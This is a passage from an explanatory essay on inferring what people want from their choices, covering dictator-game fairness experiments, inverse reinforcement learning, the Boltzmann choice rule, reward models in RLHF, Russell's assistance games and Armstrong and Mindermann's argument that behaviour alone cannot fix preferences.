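We can learn little about the proposer's β from a generous offer in this game, because he may only fear a refusal. Experimenters therefore use the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse. Suppose the dictator keeps x of the $10, where x is at least 5. Her utility is x − β(2x − 10). Each further dollar she keeps gives her a dollar but widens the gap between the players by two, so it is worth 1 − 2β to her. She shares equally if β is greater than one half and keeps everything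 if it is less. With a β of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and sharing equally is worth 5.

The formula can't easily explain someone who gives $2 of the $10, since only a person with a β of exactly one half would be willing to do that. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some dictators' penalties don't seem proportional to the gap. This is a fairly minor problem, because the penalty could be modelled with a curve instead of a straight line.

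People with the same α and β can also behave very differently under different rules. Fehr and Schmidt show that in some competitive markets a single selfish player can lead many others who strongly dislike inequality to act selfishly too. Someone who is generous in one game and selfish in another may therefore have stable preferences. To test whether her preferences are stable, an experimenter has to change something that shouldn't matter to a person with those preferences.

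### Choosing not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang did this in 2007 by changing what people knew. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) describes their design. In the open version, the dictator chose between option A, which paid her $6 and an anonymous partner $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. On Fehr and Schmidt's formula, A is worth 6 − 5β and B is worth 5, so she should choose B if β is greater than one fifth. Of 19 dictators, 14 (74 per cent) chose B.

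In the other version, the dictator's own payments were the same, but there was a 50% chance that her partner's had been swapped, so that A paid the partner $5 and B paid $1. She could click a button to find out, at no cost. Someone with a β of 0.4 should click. If she looks, she can choose B when their interests conflict, which is worth 5 to her, and A when they don't, which is worth 5.6, for an average of 5.3. If she chooses A without looking, the average is 4.8. The threshold for clicking is again a β of one fifth, so anyone who would choose B in the open version should want to look.

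But 44 per cent of the 32 dictators in this version didn't look, and 86 per cent of those chose A. When the players' interests actually conflicted, only 37 per cent of dictators chose the fair option, half the share in the open version. Dana, Weber and Kuang called the preference for fairness "illusory". They thought many people had shared mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

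The samples were small, and dictators might have stayed ignorant simply because clicking takes a little effort, or because people often judge a harmful omission less severely than a harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, addressed this by having dictators open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. Even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The result was much the same among their 54 students, half of whom were passive partners. Just over half of the dictators who could avoid the information did so, and the share of fair choices fell from 78 to 22 per cent.

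Later research confirms the effect but suggests that it is smaller. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments with 6,531 participants. They found that 40 per cent of people avoided information they could easily obtain about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when experimenters provided it. The difference in the original experiment was 37 points.

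### Giving when one could take

Other researchers changed the dictator's options. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5, any part of which he could pass on. Some dictators could also take $1 from their partner, and others could take up to $5. In a fourth version, dictators could take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

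| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could take $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could take $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the same share of people should give in every version. A dictator with a β above one half gives $2.50, so that both players end up with $7.50. She already prefers this to keeping more, so the option to take a dollar shouldn't tempt her. List tested different people in each version, but the groups differ far more than the formula allows.

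Another utility function could describe a person who prefers taking to giving, and giving to doing nothing. She would give only when she couldn't take. But it is hard to imagine what such a person wants for her partner.

In *Dictator game giving*, Bardsley (2008) found that an option to take could reverse people's generosity. In the experiment closest to List's, as List describes it, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. One possible explanation is that people value an option differently depending on what else is available. Another is that giving is an artefact of the experiment, because people try to do what they think the researcher expects. Bardsley thought the evidence favoured the second. If a researcher hands you money and asks whether you would like to share it, you may well feel that you are supposed to, but if you could also take money from your partner, doing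 nothing seems quite decent.

The version with earned money makes it harder to conclude that people don't care about fairness. The possible payments were the same as in the previous version, but 66 per cent of dictators neither gave nor took money, and only 13 of the 47 took any. Many dictators seem to have thought it wrong to take what someone had worked for. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that players treat an equal division as fair, since they enter the laboratory as equals and get their roles at random. That assumption is reasonable for a windfall but not for wages, so a formula that penalises only inequality will miss this kind of fairness.

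### A fine for lateness

When parents collect their children late from a day-care centre, a teacher has to stay behind. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini studied what happened when Israeli centres began to fine late parents. They recorded lateness for four weeks, then introduced the fine for twelve. More parents came late once there was a fine, and lateness didn't fall when the centres dropped it.

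Putting numbers on a parent's reasons shows why this is surprising. Suppose coming late is worth $5 to her, but she minds imposing on the teacher as much as she would mind losing $6. Coming late is then worth 5 − 6 = −1 overall, so she comes on time. A fine of $3 should strengthen her decision, since it lowers the value of coming late to 5 − 6 − 3 = −4. But if she thinks of the fine as paying for the teacher's time, she no longer feels she is imposing on anyone. Coming late is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, so she comes late.

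Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues write in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* that, in Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation, the fine worked like a price and made the extra care into a commodity. If so, the parent may care about fairness exactly as much as before, but her view of what would be unfair has changed.

The explanation is less convincing for the weeks after the fine ended. Parents who had come late because they were paying for it should have started coming on time again, since they were getting the teacher's time for nothing. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty can change what people know about their situation. Parents might have learned from a modest fine that the centre didn't consider lateness very serious, and they wouldn't forget this when the fine ended. Under either explanation, an economist who estimated how much parents cared about teachers from their behaviour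 before the fine would have predicted the wrong response to the fine.

### Can a richer utility function explain these results?

Many economists reply that the experiments refute only simple utility functions. People may care about what they think of themselves, what others think of them, or what the relevant norm requires, and we can add all of these to the function.

The first possible motive is self-image. A dictator might give up a dollar to avoid thinking of herself as mean. In the open version of Dana, Weber and Kuang's game, she has to share to keep her good opinion of herself. In the other version, she can choose A without clicking to see her partner's payoff and tell herself that her partner may have done well. She would rather not click, because she might then have to choose between the dollar and her self-image.

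Some people also want to look fair to others. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner in which 701 members of the German public decided how much of either €1,000 or €3,000 to give a partner. Among those with €3,000 to divide, 2.6 per cent gave exactly €500 when the partner would know the total, compared with 7.6 per cent when the partner wouldn't. A partner who didn't know the total could mistake €500 for an equal share of €1,000.

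But image concerns explain only part of this avoidance. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested 4,626 people and added a version of the game in which the dictator's payment went to another stranger, so she had no selfish choice to hide from herself. In three online studies, between 65 and 72 per cent of people avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and between 52 and 55 per cent still did when it wasn't. Among students the figures were 62 and 41 per cent. Exley and Kessler conclude that image concerns account for between 19 and 34 per cent of the avoidance in the original game. Most of the rest may come from confusion, inattention, laziness or a dislike of trading one person's interests against another's.

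This makes the people who didn't click look less hypocritical, but it also makes fairness harder to measure with this game. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compared 14 studies and found that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, with a median of 44. Some of the variation makes sense, since people are more likely to look when finding out or being fair costs less. But ignorance also falls sharply when people have to choose actively whether to look, and falls further when the information appears by default. Putting the two decisions on separate screens reduced ignorance substantially in one experiment but made almost no difference in another. Small changes in wording can matter too. An estimate of how much someone cares about fairness may therefore depend on how the experimenter laid out the screen.

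Norms may explain some of the behaviour that concern for image doesn't. Spiekermann and Weiss suggest that some people think they must make a sacrifice only when they are certain that it will help. If so, a dictator who doesn't know whether A would hurt her partner can choose it without violating any norm she accepts. Her concern for fairness would then be real, though convenient, since she could have found out with a click.

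People can also change their idea of what is fair to suit themselves, as James Konow found in an experiment that Spiekermann describes. The two people in each pair stuffed the same number of envelopes, but Konow credited one of them with more money per envelope and told both that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid person then divided their joint earnings, and on average kept 59 per cent. Konow then asked these people to divide money between two strangers in the same positions, with nothing at stake themselves. They still gave more to the better-paid stranger, while people who hadn't first divided money for themselves split it equally. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, selfishness can affect how much weight people give to fairness, but here it seems to have affected what they thought was fair.

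Konow (2022), in *Virtue Preferences*, builds several of these effects into one utility function. Leaving out some details, it is:

U = u(own money) + σ × (concern for fairness + altruism)

The concern for fairness is strongest when the other person's amount is far from what he is entitled to, which need not be half. The new element is σ, which Konow calls moral salience. It depends on the decision-maker's options and knowledge, and it falls when she can take more. In its simplest form it is p/(p + n), where p measures the opportunities to give and n the opportunities to take.

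We can see how this works by multiplying Fehr and Schmidt's β by σ in List's games. If we measure opportunities in dollars, σ is 1 when people can only give, 5/6 when they can also take $1, and 1/2 when they can take $5. A dictator with a β of 0.7 then has effective values of 0.7, 0.58 and 0.35, so she gives in the first two games and takes in the third. A dictator with a β of 0.55 has values of 0.55, 0.46 and 0.28, so she gives only in the first. The share of givers falls as dictators can take more, as it did in List's experiment. This simplified version can't be quite right, because it implies that nobody gives in the third game, but 5 of the 50 dictators did.

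### Does the fit tell us what people want?

If a utility function can depend on anything, it can fit any choices. We could give "keeping the money" a different utility in each of List's games, reproduce his results exactly, and learn nothing about why people gave. Konow's function is better because he restricts how σ can change, which lets him make predictions about new games. For example, a dictator who gives $8 when he could have taken money seems more generous than one who gives $8 when he couldn't, so a third person who can reward them should treat the first dictator better. Konow tested his theory in a new experiment and reports that the results agreed with its predictions.

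That is good evidence that σ captures something about how people decide, but it doesn't show that they want fairness. Suppose a dictator's σ falls by half when she gets the option to take money. The same fall fits two different explanations. She may care about her partner throughout but think less about him when there is money to take. Or she may only want to avoid being the meanest sort of player, and giving nothing no longer makes her one.

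Further experiments can separate some of these motives. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, distinguish fear of damage to one's social image, a changed view of the norm, and expected guilt. They object that Dana, Weber and Kuang did not separate these and allowed for other, unnamed mechanisms, which risks making the explanation impossible to refute. *Wigglers and the Willing* introduces a design in which the same people play three games. They divide money between themselves and someone else, then between two other people, and then in a situation where they can plausibly deny responsibility. If someone divides equally between strangers but keeps more for herself when she has an excuse, we have learned both what she thinks is fair and how little she wants it when nobody can blame her.

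### Sympathy and commitment

More games won't reveal the difference between two ways of caring about other people, which Amartya Sen called sympathy and commitment in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. If knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, because their suffering affects your own welfare. If knowing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Someone who acts from commitment may choose an option she expects to be worse for her than another she has.

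Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is upset when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one the first would have taken. "The smaller one", he says, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he has got. This would be a good answer if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would then have lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, even though he wanted the large one.

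Suppose that Ruth and another nurse, Nadia, both play the dictator game and divide the $10 equally. Ruth would have felt wretched if she had kept it all. Nadia would have enjoyed spending it and felt no guilt, but she thinks that people in her position ought to share. An experimenter would conclude that each has a β above one half. If β is 0.6, sharing has a utility of 5 and keeping everything a utility of 4. That may be the right order of welfare for Ruth, but it is the wrong order for Nadia, who sacrificed some of her own welfare by sharing.

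Adding self-image, norms or the list of options to the function doesn't solve this problem. A term for doing one's duty would fit Nadia's choices perfectly, but we still wouldn't know whether doing her duty makes her life better. Removing the excuses that tempt other players doesn't help either, since Ruth and Nadia might both click the button, refuse to take anything and share the money when nobody is looking. To find out which of them is worse off for having shared, the experimenter would have to ask how they would have felt if they had kept the money, and decide whether to believe them.

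## How does a machine infer what people want from what they do?

In an experiment on fairness, the researcher chooses the options and each choice is usually independent of the others, but everyday choices affect later ones. If Ruth, the nurse, takes an overtime shift, she will be tired the next evening and may have to turn down an invitation. A machine that learns what she wants by watching her has to take these later effects into account.

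### States, actions and rewards

Computer scientists usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and a reward function, r(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s.

Suppose that each evening Ruth is either rested or tired. When she is rested, she can have dinner with her friend, for a reward of 3, or work overtime, for a reward of 4. Dinner leaves her rested the next evening, and overtime leaves her tired. When she is tired, she can only stay at home, for a reward of 0, and she is rested again the next evening. "Reward" is a technical term and need not mean pay or pleasure. Ruth's reward for dinner may come from caring about her friend.

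Later rewards usually count for less. If the discount factor is γ, a number between 0 and 1, the total value of a series of evenings is:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a γ of 0.9, dinner every evening is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, which comes to 30. Working whenever Ruth is rested is worth only about 21, because she loses every second evening to tiredness. So she should go to dinner, even though overtime has the higher immediate reward. If γ were 0.2, dinner every evening would be worth 3.75 and overtime about 4.17, so she should work.

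A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. In reinforcement learning, a program finds a good policy by trial and error, using the rewards it receives. This works well for chess, where a programmer can set the reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is often unclear what reward to use, and give examples from an earlier paper of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg.

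### Working backwards from behaviour

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes inverse reinforcement learning as reversing the problem by starting with the behaviour and looking for the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the method in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. We know the states, the actions and their consequences, and we observe someone behaving optimally. The task is to find the reward function she is maximising.

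One reason for a machine to infer what people want, rather than just copy what they do, is to predict how they would act in new circumstances. We couldn't use a copy of Ruth's behaviour to predict what she would do if the hospital doubled its overtime pay, but we might be able to use her reward function. Economists infer preferences for the same purpose. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had varied too little for researchers to observe directly how drivers would respond to a lower one, so they used drivers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, and used those estimates to predict the effects of a cut. Such predictions assume that people's wants stay the same when their circumstances change. That assumption can be wrong. At the Israeli day-care centres, the fine seems to have changed how parents thought about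 being late.

As an example of Ng and Russell's problem, suppose we observe that Ruth goes to dinner whenever she is rested. We don't know her reward for dinner, d, or for overtime, w, but we know that γ is 0.9 and that tired evenings are worth 0. Dinner every evening is worth 10d. Working overtime once and then going to dinner whenever she is rested is worth w + 8.1d. Her behaviour is therefore optimal as long as w is at most 1.9d.

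The true rewards, (3, 4), satisfy this condition, but so do (3, 5), (3, −5) and (0, 0). If every action in every state has a reward of zero, every policy has the same total reward, so all policies are optimal and the reward function fits any behaviour.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy look as much better as possible than the alternatives, which a computer can find efficiently. In Ruth's case, this means making 1.9d − w as large as possible. If rewards must lie between −5 and 5, the answer is 5 for dinner and −5 for overtime. A machine using this rule would infer that Ruth hates overtime, although its immediate reward for her is actually higher than dinner's. The rule excludes the useless answer of zero everywhere, but nothing in her behaviour supports the answer it gives instead. Later work has proved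 that some of this ambiguity remains however much behaviour we observe.

For some purposes, a machine doesn't need to work out what a person wants. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can perform nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, without discovering what that standard is. Suppose a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features of her journeys, such as time saved and sharp turns avoided. A program that produces the same average amount of each feature will get the same average reward as the driver, whatever her weights are. Successful imitation is therefore no evidence that the machine has found out what the driver wants.

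The maximum-entropy method also matches the average feature counts in people's behaviour. Many patterns of behaviour have the same averages, so the method picks the most random of them to avoid assuming anything the data don't support. Methods of this family now work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips. It captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

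### Allowing for inconsistent choices

Real people don't choose the same thing every time. If Ruth goes to dinner on eight evenings out of ten and works on the other two, no single ranking of the two options explains all ten choices, unless she is indifferent. Most researchers deal with this by using the Boltzmann rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics. The probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, multiplied by a number β:

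P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

This β measures how consistently a person chooses the option with the highest utility for her. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β increases, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. The β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula is a different parameter.

With two options, the rule implies that the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between their utilities. Ruth chooses dinner four times as often as overtime, so β × gap must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Her gap is therefore 1.39 if β is 1, and 2.77 if β is 0.5.

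We can't tell which from her choices. Suppose Nadia, another nurse, also has dinner with a friend on eight evenings out of ten. She may want the dinners twice as much as Ruth does but be half as consistent about acting on what she wants. Their records would look the same, because the formula contains only the product of β and the gap. An observer who assumes that both have a β of 1 will conclude that they want the dinners equally.

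An observer can still learn how Ruth trades one thing for another if her β stays the same. Suppose the hospital raises overtime pay by £20 and she now divides her evenings equally between dinner and overtime. The extra £20 must be worth the gap to her, whether that is 1.39 or 2.77. The observer can therefore put a price on the dinner without knowing β, but can't tell whether the dinner or the money matters more to Ruth than to Nadia.

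Perfectly consistent choices cause a different problem. If Ruth goes to dinner on all ten evenings, a larger gap in value between going and not going always fits her choices better, so there is no best finite estimate. Joseph Raz thought that a real friend would not even consider selling a friendship. If we infer values this way, someone who refuses every offer would appear to value the friendship infinitely, or at least more than any sum we have tried.

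Using the rule also requires knowing the consequences of each action. When choices have later effects, researchers replace the utility in the formula with an action's long-run value, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. In the example of the rested and tired evenings, dinner has a long-run value of 30 and overtime 28.3. With a β of 1, Ruth would choose dinner about 85 per cent of the time. An observer who didn't know that overtime made her tired would conclude that her reward for dinner was 1.7 higher than for overtime, when it is actually 1 lower.

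### What do the other two evenings mean?

Ruth's two evenings of overtime could be mistakes, if she gave in to a pushy manager and would rather have gone to dinner. Or she could have had good reasons that the observer couldn't see, such as a broken boiler to pay for or a friend with a cold. Rawat and Rust explain that economists, who arrived at the same formula independently, usually assume there are hidden reasons like these. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them given everything they know, and their choices look random only to an outsider. Much of machine learning uses the formula without this explanation and just adds a bonus for varied behaviour.

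The mathematics is the same either way, but a machine designed to help Ruth should have tried to get her to dinner on those two evenings if missing it was a mistake, and left her alone otherwise.

However the rule is interpreted, people often don't behave as it predicts. For example, it predicts that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same when a third becomes available. Suppose the hospital now offers Ruth overtime on either of two wards, and she doesn't care which. The rule gives dinner and the two shifts probabilities in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, so she should now go to dinner only 67 per cent of the time. It is hard to see why a choice between identical shifts should make her less keen to see her friend. The rule also doesn't fit Erna, the polite guest who takes an apple only if there is also an orange, or List's dictators, who gave less when they could also take.

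The rule also implies that people make serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are often systematic. People overestimate small probabilities, for example, and fear losses more than they value equal gains. Russell's example is a chess player who makes a move that allows her opponent to force a win. An observer who assumed that she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. The Boltzmann rule avoids that conclusion if she blunders rarely, but it gives the wrong answer if she is a beginner. If winning is worth 1 to her and losing −1, the rule with a β of 2 predicts that she will choose a losing move over a winning one less than 2 per cent of the time. If she can't see far enough ahead to tell the moves apart, she will choose the losing one about half the time, and the rule will imply that she doesn't care whether she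 wins.

### Learning from comparisons between answers

Researchers also apply the Boltzmann rule to what people say they prefer. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots and other AI systems. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Such judgements are useful partly because people find it easier to say which of two things is better than how good each one is, as course slides from Stanford note.

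The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. They adjust the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1. If people choose answer A over answer B eight times out of ten, the difference between the scores is 1.39, just as it was for Ruth's dinners. The rule depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change its predictions. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

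The reward model learns which answer people pick. They may pick an answer because it is more accurate, friendlier or longer, but the comparison doesn't record the reason. If longer answers score higher, the developers can't tell from the choices alone whether people wanted more detail or took length as a sign of care.

The same score can also hide disagreement. Suppose ten people each compare A and B once, and eight choose A. All ten may slightly prefer A, and two chose B by mistake, or eight may strongly prefer A and two strongly prefer B. The difference in scores is 1.39 in both cases. If they really do disagree, a developer who treats the result as the preference of one slightly inconsistent person will train the chatbot to give two of them an answer they dislike.

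### Russell's proposal

Russell, who posed the problem with Ng, later gave inferred preferences a much larger role. He thinks AI developers have been wrong to build machines that pursue a fixed objective, because nobody can write down human objectives completely and correctly. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he proposed three principles instead. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. It should learn about them from human behaviour.

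Uncertainty about what people want gives a machine a reason to ask them. Suppose an assistant program can sign Ruth up for an extra shift, and the shift is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to her. Signing her up without asking is worth 0 on average. If the program asks first and signs her up only if she agrees, the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. A program already certain of what she wanted would gain nothing by asking. Russell and his colleagues have shown that, for similar reasons, an uncertain machine has some incentive, or at worst no disincentive, to let people switch it off.

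The value of asking depends on people knowing what they want. If Ruth gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time, asking her is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and if her answers are no better than chance, asking is worth nothing.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the general case as an assistance game. A person and a machine both aim to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Because she knows the machine is watching, she may act to teach it, for instance by doing something slowly or with exaggeration. The machine then has to interpret her actions as lessons, not just as examples of optimal behaviour.

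Russell counts much more than purchases and clicks as behaviour, including commands, requests, permissions and failures to act, along with the things people have made and the societies they have built. He treats people's choices as evidence of their underlying preferences, whereas strict revealed preference theory defines preferences by choices. In his example, a chess player preferred to win even though she chose a losing move.

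Russell also defines a preference broadly, as a ranking of complete futures or of gambles between them. A complete future includes what happens to everyone, so Ruth's wish for her friend to recover is as much a preference as her liking for a good dinner. The proposal therefore doesn't assume that people are selfish. In a passage from his 2019 book that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says he avoids the word "values" because it suggests that he wants to install a moral code in machines. He wants them to predict "which life that person would prefer", with a separate model for each person.

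This breadth makes it harder to say what the machine achieves by satisfying people's preferences. If it adds up everyone's preferences, it will count some benefits twice, as with the room that Ruth would pay to keep open for patients' relatives. People also have preferences about others that nobody should want a machine to satisfy. Russell lists the preferences of evil people among the problems that researchers still have to solve. A designer could give sadism no weight, but that would add a moral judgement about which preferences count. The machine can't simply infer that judgement from people's behaviour, because some of that behaviour is cruel.

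Russell acknowledges further difficulties. People organise their actions around larger commitments, such as writing an essay, and a machine that doesn't know about the essay will make little sense of individual keystrokes. People's preferences also change with experience. He suspects that children acquire many of theirs by something like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing the preferences that would explain what the people around them do. Because preferences change, a machine has to decide whether to serve those a person has now or those they will have in ten years, and changing them might be easier than satisfying them.

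### People who are still learning

Most methods assume that the person already knows what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about a person who is still finding out, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers. The observer sees her choices but not her rewards, and what it can infer depends on how we assume she learns.

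One assumption is that she has "no regret" in the long run. This means the average difference between what she gets and what she would have got from the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as she does simply by guessing that whatever she chose last time is best. But it can't reliably learn anything else about her preferences. Suppose she chooses thrillers every time. She may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all films equally, and she has no regret in either case. The paper proves that no method can do better in general, however long the observer watches.

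Alternatively, the observer can assume that she follows the Boltzmann rule and that her estimates of her own rewards gradually become accurate. Her less frequent choices then show how much worse she thinks those options are. The observer counts how often she chooses each option, takes logarithms and divides by β.

Suppose Ruth has only just met her friend. For ten evenings she divides her time equally between dinner and overtime, and after that she chooses dinner eight times out of ten. With a β of 1, the true gap is 1.39. After 20 evenings she has chosen dinner 13 times, so the observer's estimate is ln(13/7), or 0.62. The estimate rises to about 1.22 after 110 evenings and 1.37 after 1,010, because her early experiments matter less and less. The paper proves a general version. If Ruth's own errors shrink quickly enough, the observer's average error falls roughly with the square root of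 the number of choices, so a hundred times as many choices reduce it to about a tenth.

This encouraging result depends on strong assumptions. The observer must know β. If Ruth's β is 0.5 and the observer uses 1, the estimated gap will settle at 1.39 instead of the true 2.77, and further observation won't correct it. Ruth must also have chosen every option at least once, and the guarantee is weakest when she chooses some options very rarely. This is a problem for learning about loyalty, because most people hardly ever betray a friend. When choices affect later states, the method estimates the long-run values of actions, not the immediate rewards behind them.

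Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option, which real people don't. They leave more realistic learners to future work, and it remains a conjecture that an observer can match such a person's best choices with similar guarantees. They also assume that what the person likes is fixed and that she gradually discovers it. This may be true of thrillers, but it is less clearly true of a friendship, where spending time with someone can make us care about him more.

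### A separate reward for each value

A single reward function doesn't show whether Ruth chose a route home because it was quick or because it was safe. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to separate such considerations in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They start with a list of values that matter in a particular setting. Their method uses comparisons and demonstrations to learn a reward function for each value, which measures how well an action serves that value, and a set of weights for each person. A person's overall reward is the weighted sum of the rewards for each value.

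Suppose one route scores 3 for speed and 1 for safety, while another scores 1 for speed and 2 for safety. If Ruth gives speed a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the quicker route is better for her by 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1. If she takes it and we assume she chooses optimally, w must be at least one third. Further choices between other routes would narrow the range.

But if the quicker route is also safer by the same amount, she will take it whatever her weights are, and we learn nothing about them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues met this kind of problem in one of their two simulations, where agents chose routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The values were correlated, which made it harder to learn how much each mattered to an agent. In the other simulation, about firefighters, the harder task was to learn what the values meant in practice.

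The approach has an advantage over learning a single score, because a person could look at the weights and say that they were wrong. But people have to supply the list of values, so the method can't discover that Ruth cares about something they left out. It also assumes that the values on the list mainly guide her behaviour, and that a large enough gain in one can always make up for a loss in another. The second assumption is reasonable for speed and safety on the way home. But if the list contained friendship and money, any positive weight on money would imply that Ruth would give up a friendship for a large enough payment.

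## Can behaviour reveal what people want for its own sake?

To infer what Ruth wants from what she does, a machine has to assume something about how she chooses, for instance that she chooses optimally or follows the Boltzmann rule. Since people make systematic mistakes, it would be better if the machine could also use her behaviour to learn how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both what someone wants and how they choose. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

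Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which records what she wants, and a planner p, which covers everything that leads from her wants to her behaviour, including her reasoning, habits and biases. The planner takes a reward function and produces her policy, π. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so more data wouldn't help.

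Suppose Ruth always goes to dinner with her friend when she could work overtime instead. At least three explanations fit:

| Reward for dinner | Reward for overtime | How Ruth chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes the option with the higher reward |
| −1 | 0 | She takes the option with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | She goes to dinner whatever the rewards are |

An assistant that thought Ruth wanted these dinners would keep her evenings free for them. If it thought she dreaded them and always did what she dreaded, it would try to fill her evenings with overtime.

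The general argument has four steps:

1. Any reward function fits any behaviour. Whatever R is, we can pair it with a planner that ignores R and always produces π.
2. Some of the useless explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Such a program must contain enough information to reproduce everything Ruth does, so it can't be much shorter than a description of her policy. But "she does π whatever the rewards are" adds only a few symbols to that description. So does "she gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes, and maximises it".
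3. The correct explanation has an opposite that is almost equally simple. We put a minus sign in front of every reward, and have the planner pursue the reverse of any reward function we give it. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same.
4. The correct explanation is probably much longer than the shortest ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

The second and third steps depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is written "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore impose a mild condition, considering only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign.

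The fourth step is a conjecture. A correct account of someone's planner must include the exact size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and nobody has found a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour. These facts make the conjecture plausible, but the third step doesn't depend on it. Even if the correct explanation were the simplest, one in which Ruth wants exactly the opposite would be nearly as simple.

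Opposite wants can lead to the same choice in ordinary situations, not just in the absurd-sounding case of a person who always minimises what she wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and must call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing as if he does. If Alice wants his money and judges his hand by the odds, she will call because she expects to win. If she is in love with him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges his hand by his confidence, she will call because she expects to lose.

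We could probably find out which by watching Alice play when she knew what Bob held. But that test assumes she would then act sensibly on what she wanted. We could also look at how she reaches her decision, to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This goes beyond behaviour, and we would have to know which parts of her thinking represented the cards.

People judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which we didn't get from observation alone. They compare their result to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is only partly right, because what Alice wants is a fact about her, and evidence other than her behaviour could bear on it. But deciding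 which of her choices were mistakes may well require a judgement about how she ought to reason.

Simplicity is more useful once we have assumed a planner. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study people whose rewards can change over time. They look for the reward function that changes as seldom as possible while still explaining the behaviour. They assume that behaviour is optimal apart from a known kind of randomness, which rules out a person who pursues the opposite of what she wants. Even so, they note that someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

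### A visit and a house move

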